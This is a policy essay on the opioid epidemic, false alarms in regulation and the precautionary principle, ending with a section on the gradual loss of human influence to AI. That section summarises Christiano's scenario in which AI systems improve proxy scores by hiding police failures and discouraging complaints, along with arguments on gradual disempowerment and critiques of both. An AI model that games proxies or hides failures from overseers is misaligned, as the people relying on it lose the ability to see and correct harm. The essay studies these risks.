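Many doctors had learned to fear opioids, and a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, printed in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980, helped to reassure them. Porter and Jick had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received an opioid at least once. They found only four documented cases of addiction among recipients with no history of it, a rate of about 0.03%. But these patients took the drugs in hospital, under supervision, and nobody checked what happened to them after they went home.

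In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues found 608 papers that cited the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of them, or 72%, used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491, or 81%, did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations rose sharply after OxyContin's approval. One paper asserted that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", according to CBS News. Inverse's own article mistakenly summarised the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain.

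In a passage quoted in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Leung's team concluded that these citations contributed to the crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. The team counted citations, not prescriptions, so it could not show how many doctors the letter persuaded. Purdue's sales staff were also spreading the same message in person. A 2015 review by Kevin Vowles and colleagues put the rate of addiction among patients taking opioids for chronic pain at 8% to 12%, a few hundred times the rate in the letter.

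### What each agency missed

Newspapers began reporting OxyContin abuse in early 2000. Most of the bodies that could have responded treated a doctor's prescription as evidence of medical need, so the growth in prescribing alarmed them less than it should have.

In July 2001 the FDA removed the sentence about abuse from OxyContin's label and added its strongest type of warning. It also changed the approved use to pain that needs round-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time". The FDA meant this to help doctors choose suitable patients, but critics objected that it endorsed long-term use, which no long trial had tested. In 2003 the agency warned Purdue about advertisements that left out the risk of death. By then about 2.8 million people had used OxyContin for non-medical purposes, up from 400,000 in 1999. The FDA's 2012 safety programme required manufacturers to offer training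 to doctors but did not require doctors to take it. The agency also often acted without outside advice. According to the *Timeline of FDA Approval of Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2016), from Senator Markey's office, the FDA had approved 11 opioids with abuse-deterrent properties since 2010 and held advisory committee meetings for only four of them.

The DEA's production quotas were supposed to match the country's legitimate medical needs. The agency estimated those needs largely from past sales and prescriptions, so doctors who prescribed too much in one year helped raise the limit for the next. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the oxycodone quota had grown by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013, and that the DEA did not cut it substantially until 2017. According to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*,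 Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect, then used their prescriptions to justify requests for higher quotas.

The DEA also had the shipment records. When a court released them in 2019, journalists counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped to American pharmacies and other buyers between 2006 and 2012. Over two years, wholesalers sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That excess was obvious without statistical analysis, but the inspector general found that the DEA had not used its data effectively to detect such cases.

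**State medical boards.** In 1998 the national federation of state medical boards issued model guidelines assuring doctors that they need not fear discipline for prescribing opioids for legitimate pain. The boards were responding to the fact that many patients, including people dying of cancer, were getting too little relief. In 1999 Oregon's board disciplined a doctor for undertreating pain. But the federation also took money from opioid makers, and the boards had little idea how much abuse there was. When GAO asked how many of their investigations involved OxyContin, they could not provide the number.

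From January 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, required them to assess every patient's pain. The standards did not require opioids, but opioids were a quick way to lower a pain score. Purdue helped to pay for the commission's educational programmes on pain and distributed some of its teaching materials. Opioid prescribing had already been rising for years, so the standards can at most have added to the increase.

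Congressional committees held hearings on OxyContin in December 2001 and February 2002, but no major law followed. In April 2016 Congress passed a bill, without a recorded vote, that made it harder for the DEA to freeze the shipments of a company it suspected. Reporters later blamed the law for weakening enforcement, but the DEA had already cut its freeze orders from 65 in 2011 to nine in 2014.

The deaths also showed up in national statistics, but late. GAO complained in 2003 that the data on abuse were unreliable, incomplete and out of date, and many death certificates did not name the drug. Even so, Leonard Paulozzi and colleagues at the CDC reported in 2006 that by 2002 prescription opioids were involved in more deaths than either heroin or cocaine. The CDC did not call the problem an epidemic until 2011.

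Florida's experience suggests that regulators could have done much more with the powers they had. Of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices in 2010, 98 worked in Florida, many of them in cash-only "pill mills". The state then restricted these clinics, and police and the DEA raided them. Oxycodone deaths in Florida fell by about half between 2010 and 2012.

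### Guilty pleas and settlements

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. The company and three executives paid about $635 million, and none of the executives went to prison. The penalty was less than a year's sales of OxyContin, which had passed $1 billion annually by 2001. It deterred very little, since the crimes Purdue Pharma admitted in November 2020, including fraud against the DEA and kickbacks to doctors, began in 2007.

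States, cities and counties brought thousands of lawsuits, using much the same approach as the states had used against tobacco companies. The largest agreements were:

| Agreement | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in 2022 | Three drug wholesalers and Johnson & Johnson | $26 billion |
| Announced in 2022 | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | About $14 billion |
| Approved in 2025 | Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family | $7.4 billion |

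The federal government made separate claims against the pharmacies and settled for much less. Walmart agreed to pay $50 million in August 2026 (Law360, *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*), and PBS News reported in October that CVS had agreed to pay $315 million (*CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

Purdue took longest because its owners, the Sackler family, wanted protection from future lawsuits. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after the Sacklers had withdrawn about $11 billion over roughly a decade. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shielded the family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that the revised plan let creditors accept a smaller payment and keep their right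 to sue the family. A court approved the plan in November 2025.

On 28 April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Purdue to more than $5.5 billion in criminal penalties. The Justice Department will collect only $225 million of this, so that more money goes to the states and other creditors (KTVU, 2026, *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*). Purdue ceased to exist three days later. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, is a nonprofit that will sell treatments for addiction and overdose at or below cost (Knauth, 2026, *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*). Most of the settlement goes to state and local governments. Individual victims share $865 million, and the administrators had already rejected about 40% of their claims. The Sacklers are still paying into the settlement, and in October a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard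 Sackler's mansion in Connecticut, which will help to fund it (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush and turned to gel in water. The FDA decided in 2013 that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and refused to accept generic copies of it. The refusal also protected Purdue from competition, since its patents on the old tablet were expiring.

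The new tablet reduced the abuse of OxyContin. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% before the new tablet to 13% less than two years after it. But when the researchers interviewed about 100 people who had used both versions, two-thirds said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

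Economists then asked whether the new tablet had saved lives. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin abuse had been most common, and that this difference between states appeared only after 2010. They had expected this pattern if the tablet had pushed people to heroin, and estimated that the tablet could explain up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths over the next few years. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that each prescription opioid death the tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

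These estimates may be too high. Wilson Compton and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that heroin use had begun to rise before the change, as heroin became cheaper and easier to find. Both groups of economists also had to assume that nothing else changed after 2010 in the states with the most OxyContin abuse, but some of those states were closing pill mills at the time. Still, the evidence of switching is strong, and there is little sign that the new tablet reduced total deaths.

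Most people who misused painkillers never took heroin. In a 2013 federal study, about 80% of new heroin users had misused painkillers earlier, but fewer than 4% of people who misused painkillers started using heroin within five years. With millions of people misusing pills, that small share was enough to create a large new market for heroin.

From about 2013 dealers increasingly mixed heroin with illicit fentanyl or replaced it. Fentanyl is about 50 times as strong, so a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in a much smaller package, and a small mixing error can kill the user. The CDC's counts of deaths involving each type of opioid, which overlap because many people die with several drugs in their blood, show how the epidemic changed:

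| Year | Common prescription opioids | Heroin | Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 2010 | 10,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2017 | 14,500 | 15,500 | 28,500 |
| 2023 | About 10,000 | 4,000 | 72,800 |

Doctors nearly halved their rate of opioid prescribing between 2012 and 2020, while overdose deaths more than doubled. Regulators had reduced exposure to prescription opioids, but by then most of the deaths came from illegal drugs, which they could not limit through approvals, prescribing rules or production quotas.

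Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at nearly 108,000 in 2022. They fell to 105,007 in 2023 and 79,384 in 2024 (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*). The number fell to nearly 68,000 in the year to March 2026, although deaths rose in at least 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). The CDC credits more treatment, changes in the illicit drug supply and wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, but it has not estimated how much each contributed.

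The decline could reverse, at least in the West. Tanz and colleagues found that the concentration of fentanyl in urine samples from patients in treatment there fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled by the third quarter of 2026. Over much of this period, fentanyl powder was replacing counterfeit pills, which are usually weaker.

### Drug supply or economic despair?

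The Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton grouped overdoses with suicides and alcoholic liver disease as "deaths of despair". They observed that all three had risen among middle-aged white Americans without a university degree, whose wages, marriages and communities had been deteriorating for decades. If they are right that despair drives these deaths, restricting one drug would mostly lead unhappy people to another.

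Economic decline seems to have contributed to the epidemic. In 2020 Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found that five years after a car plant closed, opioid deaths in the surrounding area were about 85% higher than expected from similar areas where plants stayed open. But Christopher Ruhm calculated that changing economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015. Many other rich countries also lost factories without having an opioid epidemic on this scale.

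The best evidence for the supply explanation comes from differences in state prescribing rules. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on three-part forms and send one copy to the state. Purdue's market research showed that doctors there were reluctant to prescribe OxyContin, so the company concentrated its marketing elsewhere. Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell (2022) found that overdose deaths in these five states had not been unusually low before 1996 but grew much more slowly than elsewhere afterwards. They estimated that the other states would have had about a third fewer overdose deaths through 2017 if they had had the same rule when OxyContin went on sale.

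Five states are a small sample, but the economists found a similar gap when they compared these states, which include some of the largest, with other large states. Economic trends did not explain the gap. Supply therefore explains the epidemic's timing and size better than economic decline does, though decline helps explain which communities were hurt most. The result also suggests that a modest obstacle to prescribing that is in place when a drug arrives can prevent more harm than much stricter rules introduced 15 years later.

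### Restrictions and patients in pain

In March 2016 the CDC published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to start with other treatments, use the lowest effective dose and avoid exceeding the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day without a good reason. The guideline was voluntary and meant mainly for primary care doctors. But insurers, pharmacies and several states turned its cautions into fixed limits, and some doctors abruptly cut the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years.

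Many of those patients complained that they were suffering because other people were addicted, and there is evidence that some were harmed. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied about 114,000 Americans on stable, high doses of opioids. After doctors began reducing doses, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 people a year, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses stayed the same. Mental health crises were more than twice as common. Doctors may have reduced some doses because the patients were already in trouble, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference.

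The case for giving fewer new patients opioids is much stronger. In a trial published in 2018, Erin Krebs and colleagues randomly assigned 240 veterans with chronic back, hip or knee pain to opioids or to other painkillers. After a year the opioid group functioned no better and had slightly more pain. A trial like this would have been useful in 1995. But this one can't show how to treat someone who has taken opioids for ten years, because Krebs's team excluded patients who were already on long-term opioid treatment.

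In April 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly could lead to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and the people who wrote the guideline publicly objected to how others had applied it. The CDC's 2022 revision took the dose limits out of its main recommendations and advised against rapid dose reductions, but by then some patients had spent six years under rules that the CDC had never meant to impose.

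## False alarms and the cost of acting early

Governments can correct a harm too forcefully, as they did for some pain patients, and they can also act against a harm that doesn't exist. The seven cases cannot show how often that second error happens, because all of them involved real hazards. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and governments ignore them all for decades. A historian of late corrections would write only about those 20, and in every case the officials would have been wrong to ignore the warning. The same would be true if 90 of the warnings had been correct.

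The editors of the 2001 "Late lessons" report knew about this problem. They asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Even counting the 2013 volume, only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

A fairer sample would include warnings regardless of whether they proved true. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this by re-examining an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. If the 31 were a random sample, the share of all warnings that were true could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. But the sample was not random, because the list included only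 warnings that had become public controversies. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. He found no link between how much news coverage a warning received and whether it proved true.

### The 88 alleged false positives

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the main attempt to study needless regulation. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false positives, most of them supplied by a handful of authors.

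The team accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from the UN climate panel. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles.

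The updated version, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, sorts the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
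| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some critics' lists of false alarms were plainly unreliable because they included the thinning of the ozone layer, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But counting only false alarms that led to regulation leaves out others that did damage without it. No health agency withdrew the MMR vaccine after a 1998 paper suggested a link with autism, yet vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents were frightened.

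Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats appears not to operate in people.

American regulators allowed companies to irradiate canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew permission in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. Some people may have died because of the delay, since irradiation kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. But shoppers were also reluctant to buy irradiated food, and better hygiene can prevent many of the same illnesses.

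In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the crop again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. The extra planting and the swine flu programme were both responses to natural diseases, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a government restricts a product.

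### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it. Every new flu strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. The last two pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and both times most of the vaccine had come too late.

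A government advisory committee met on 10 March and favoured vaccinating everyone. Most members thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but nobody stated a number at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, because he disliked injecting 200 million people without a clear need. The committee never properly discussed his suggestion. David Sencer, who directed the CDC, thought flu would spread faster than clinics could distribute a stored vaccine. President Ford announced the vaccination programme two weeks after the meeting and asked Congress for $135 million.

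Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received it by 16 December, when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. They estimated the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. The swine flu virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, while at those rates the vaccine would have caused nearly 400 cases of the syndrome and about 20 deaths.

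Federal, state and local agencies spent at least $124 million on the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The damage to trust is harder to express in dollars, but *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

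Sencer, who lost his job over the programme, defended it 30 years later with his colleague Millar, who had run it. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, because a pandemic would be far worse than unnecessary vaccinations. They conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based only on the evidence from Fort Dix deserved serious debate.

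Their argument depends on how likely an epidemic was. *From jurisdiction to veridiction* (Zhikharevich and Paul, 2025) describes an analysis that the physician Stephen Schoenbaum and two colleagues published later in 1976. Schoenbaum's team surveyed epidemiologists and estimated that an epidemic would cost $6 billion. If the probability of an epidemic was 10%, vaccinating everyone was the best policy only if giving the vaccine cost less than 50 cents a person.

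A rough calculation for the actual programme gives a similar result. It vaccinated about a fifth of Americans. If that had prevented a fifth of the $6 billion in losses, it would have saved $1.2 billion, so spending about $224 million would have made sense only if the chance of an epidemic was above 19%. That is near the top of the committee members' private range. The true threshold was probably lower, because more people would have sought vaccination if swine flu had appeared. The programme was therefore a defensible gamble, but Alexander's proposal to store the vaccine deserved a proper hearing, because it would have avoided the paralysis cases and most of the lawsuits.

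### How often are warnings wrong?

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objected that they had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. They also treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the risks of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were real. Such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

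Hansen's team published a reply the same year. In the 2013 version, Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, partly because deciding what counts as an acceptable risk is a policy judgement. They said they had set out their categories openly so others could repeat the work, and that they remained confident in the main result because there were so many cases.

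The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Hansen's team required high confidence that a risk was absent, which is hard to obtain. By 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. When years of research have found no harm, critics of a regulation might reasonably call it a mistake, but Hansen's team would usually call the case unsettled.

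The share of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Of the 32 settled cases, four were false alarms, or one in eight, and 28 were real risks. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. If Cox is right about some of the "real" risks, it would be higher still.

Neither figure is an error rate for warnings in general. The 88 cases came from critics looking for mistakes, who had no reason to list well-founded rules that nobody disputed and may have missed needless rules too obscure to attract attention. The study shows that many famous examples of over-regulation are poor examples. It cannot support Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, because nobody has counted both in the same set of warnings.

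Using the study to recommend more precaution raises another problem. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives are scarce partly because lawsuits, cost-benefit requirements and industry pressure stop agencies from acting on weak evidence. If so, agencies that acted on weaker evidence would produce more false positives. If they had acted on all the warnings in Mazur's sample, they would have been wrong about two times in five.

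### When to wait for more evidence

A high rate of false alarms doesn't settle whether to act on a warning, because acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a warning about a product has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, the product does $4 billion of harm each year it is in use. Restricting the product costs $1 billion a year, and a ten-year study will show whether the warning is true.

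If the government waits for the study, it risks a 20% chance of $40 billion in harm, an expected cost of $8 billion. Restricting the product during the study costs $10 billion for certain. Waiting is cheaper here, and early restriction would be cheaper only if the warning had more than a 25% chance of being true.

Now suppose that the product leaves a residue that keeps doing damage after sales stop, as leaded gasoline did in soil. If the warning is true, each year of use then does $10 billion of harm in total. A late ban cannot undo the harm from the first ten years, so the expected cost of waiting rises to $20 billion, and early restriction is worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

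The table extends the example to 30 years, without discounting later costs. It gives expected costs in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Harm ends when use ends | Harm continues after use ends |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 24 | 60 |
| Restrict for 30 years | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict now, lift if the study finds no harm | 14 | 14 |
| Wait, restrict if the study finds harm | 12 | 24 |

Without the study, the government would spend at least $24 billion in the first case and $30 billion in the second. With it, those minimums fall to $12 billion and $14 billion, so the study is worth up to $12 billion in the first case and $16 billion in the second. A study that took two years instead of ten would be worth more, and would reduce the difference between acting early and waiting to $2 billion or less. Much of the argument about precaution therefore matters less when research is fast.

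Two changes to the assumptions can reverse the results. If industry builds so much around the product that a ban after ten years costs an extra $15 billion, waiting has the higher expected cost even when the harm stops once use does ($15 billion, against $14 billion for early restriction). If early restriction leads companies to abandon a harmless product that would have brought $15 billion in later benefits, the expected cost of restricting early rises by $12 billion, to $26 billion, and waiting is slightly cheaper even when the harm continues after use stops.

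The example also assumes that the study works equally well under either policy. It may not for a harm that takes 40 years to appear, because a complete ban leaves researchers with fewer exposed people to study.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that governments should be ready to act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy on the principle, and an American court read a similar idea into the Clean Air Act when it upheld limits on lead in 1976. Stronger versions of the principle require manufacturers to show that their products are safe.

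Supporters of early action argue that ordinary scientific caution favours inaction. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean points out that people often treat the lack of a statistically significant result as evidence of safety, although the study may have been too small or its measurements too crude to detect the harm. He wants researchers to ask how large the harm could be. Regulators have nearly always lowered exposure limits for hazardous substances as evidence accumulated, which suggests that the first limits were usually too lax.

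Waiting also makes sense only if somebody is doing the research. Grandjean searched 78 journals for articles on 13 widely produced chemicals that American regulators considered a priority for study. Five of them did not appear in any article between 2000 and 2009. The same journals published about 35 articles on lead for each one on triclosan, a germ-killing chemical used in cosmetics. The European Environment Agency reports that the EU had a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and spent only about 3% of it on their possible hazards.

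Hansen and Tickner add that governments can quickly correct a needless restriction, and that restrictions encourage invention. Saccharin's troubles, for example, created an opening for other sweeteners. The argument about invention is weak without an estimate of what the same companies would have invented otherwise.

Opponents reply that precaution can also harm people. A ban on nitrites might have reduced cancer but caused more botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, so in 1978 American officials lowered the permitted amount instead. When caution delays a useful drug, patients can die waiting for it. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) warned against applying the precautionary principle to information technology. Mazur notes that false alarms also damage regulators' credibility, which makes the next real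 hazard harder to handle.

The most serious objection to the precautionary principle is that it may not tell officials what to do. In 1976 Ford's advisers recommended vaccinating everyone as a precaution, while Alexander thought caution meant not injecting people until they needed it. The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in 2006 and argued that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule. Boyer-Kassem rejected that conclusion in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Their dispute has little bearing on the Rio version, which rules out one excuse for delay but does not rank the options.

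That modest version is easy to defend, and the worked example supports it whenever harm is lasting and a restriction can easily be reversed. The stronger versions need better evidence that governments lift restrictions when the danger proves false. Governments have a mixed record in the accepted false positives. Officials stopped the swine flu programme within three months of the first injections, but the saccharin warning that Congress required in 1977 stayed until 2000.

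## How gradual loss of human influence to AI compares

Nobody yet knows whether the warning that people could gradually lose influence to AI is correct. It rests on two main arguments, one about the goals AI systems pursue and one about why institutions serve people.

### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help worked. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so Christiano expects AI to become much better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide.

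Institutions would then rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force might judge its AI by the number of complaints and how safe residents say they feel. At first the AI might improve both measures by preventing crime, but later it could improve them further by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Officials could correct the proxy each time they noticed a problem, until the systems became too complex for people to follow. People would also be getting richer, and experts would have good reasons to disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano therefore thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that something has gone wrong.

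People do notice some bad proxies. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of George Dantzig, a mathematician who used an early computer to plan the best possible diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig ruled out vinegar, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

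Harm is harder to notice when it comes from pursuing a measure that looks sensible. The pain scores that American hospitals used from 2001 looked sensible, and opioids were a quick way to lower them. Death certificates eventually showed the damage because they were independent of the scores. Christiano's scenario is most plausible where there is no such independent record of deaths or other harm, or where AI systems also produce that record.

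### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that voting and consumer choice are only part of why institutions serve people. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and follow orders. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled workers, and even a dictator depends on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, although it is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

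If ordinary people paid 80% of a government's taxes and a tenth of them stopped working and spending in protest, the government would lose about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90% of the taxes and ordinary people paid 10%, the same protest would cost the government about 1%.

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The evidence on whether this weakens democracy is mixed. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found that oil had not generally made countries less democratic over the long run, though other researchers dispute this. Oil states also still need human police and soldiers, so they cannot show what would happen if a government needed neither.

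The obvious remedies could create new problems. For example, a government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer needed them.

### Missing steps

Critics object that these accounts jump from widespread use of AI to a loss of control without explaining how one leads to the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic needs. Voters and governments would have years or months to respond between the last two steps. The number of steps also affects how likely the conclusion is. With five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 33%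 likely. If each step is 95% likely, the conclusion is 77% likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that restrains it, and that they leave out organised opposition. This is partly unfair to Kulveit's team, who discuss how governments might restrain markets and explain why they expect this to fail. But Jedlička is right that past harms met determined opponents. People also react to harms they expect. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help American workers adapt to AI, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Nobody had established by then that AI was reducing employment overall.

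Opponents of lead and tobacco won through courts, elections and consumer pressure. If Kulveit's team is right, AI would weaken some of these while creating the need for them. Much therefore depends on whether people organise opposition while they still have enough influence to succeed.

AI could also help people correct the problem. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. He therefore expected either recovery or a nearly total loss of control, with little time spent in between. Earlier in that discussion, Christiano had written that in the median outcome people would make AI trustworthy enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay describes how failure might look and does not forecast that failure is likely.

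### Measuring human influence

Compared with leaded gasoline, a gradual loss of influence would be harder to detect and possibly harder to reverse:

| Factor | Leaded gasoline | Loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood | None agreed |
| Baseline | Ancient ice and bones | Patchy records of how people make decisions now |
| Identifiable victims | Children with high blood lead | Hardly any |
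| Latency | Years | Unknown |
| Substitutes | Other ways to prevent knocking | Human work, or AI under closer human direction |
| Entrenchment | Engines and refineries | Firms, ministries and armies built around AI |
| Reversibility | Blood lead fell quickly, but brain damage lasted | Depends on whether people keep the power to reverse it |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators:

- the share of national income that goes to workers, and the share that goes to AI
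- the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make
- the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision
- the proportion of popular books, videos and other content that people create
- the complexity of new laws, and the part AI plays in drafting and applying them

Each of these indicators can change for reasons other than AI. Kulveit's team describes labour's share of American income as stable at around 60% for over a century, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, using a different measure, reported a fall from about 64% before 2000 to about 58% in 2010. Generative AI could not have caused that fall. Laws can also become more complex without AI.

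Some indicators of human influence could stay the same while that influence fell. If a bank requires a manager to sign every loan that its AI recommends, people officially make 100% of the lending decisions. But a manager who approves 300 recommendations a day and never rejects one has little influence over the lending decisions. Counting rejections would help, but a low number could also mean that the AI gives good advice. Kulveit's team lists as an open research question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

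### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report actual employment of about 31.9 million against a projected 33.4 million. They quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

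The shortfall in white-collar jobs depends on the baseline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, less than half the shortfall measured against the earlier trend. That trend is also uncertain. If growth after 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points a year slower even without AI, the shortfall is nearly 500,000 jobs smaller. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that standard statistics capture new kinds of work poorly, so they may miss some of the jobs that AI creates.

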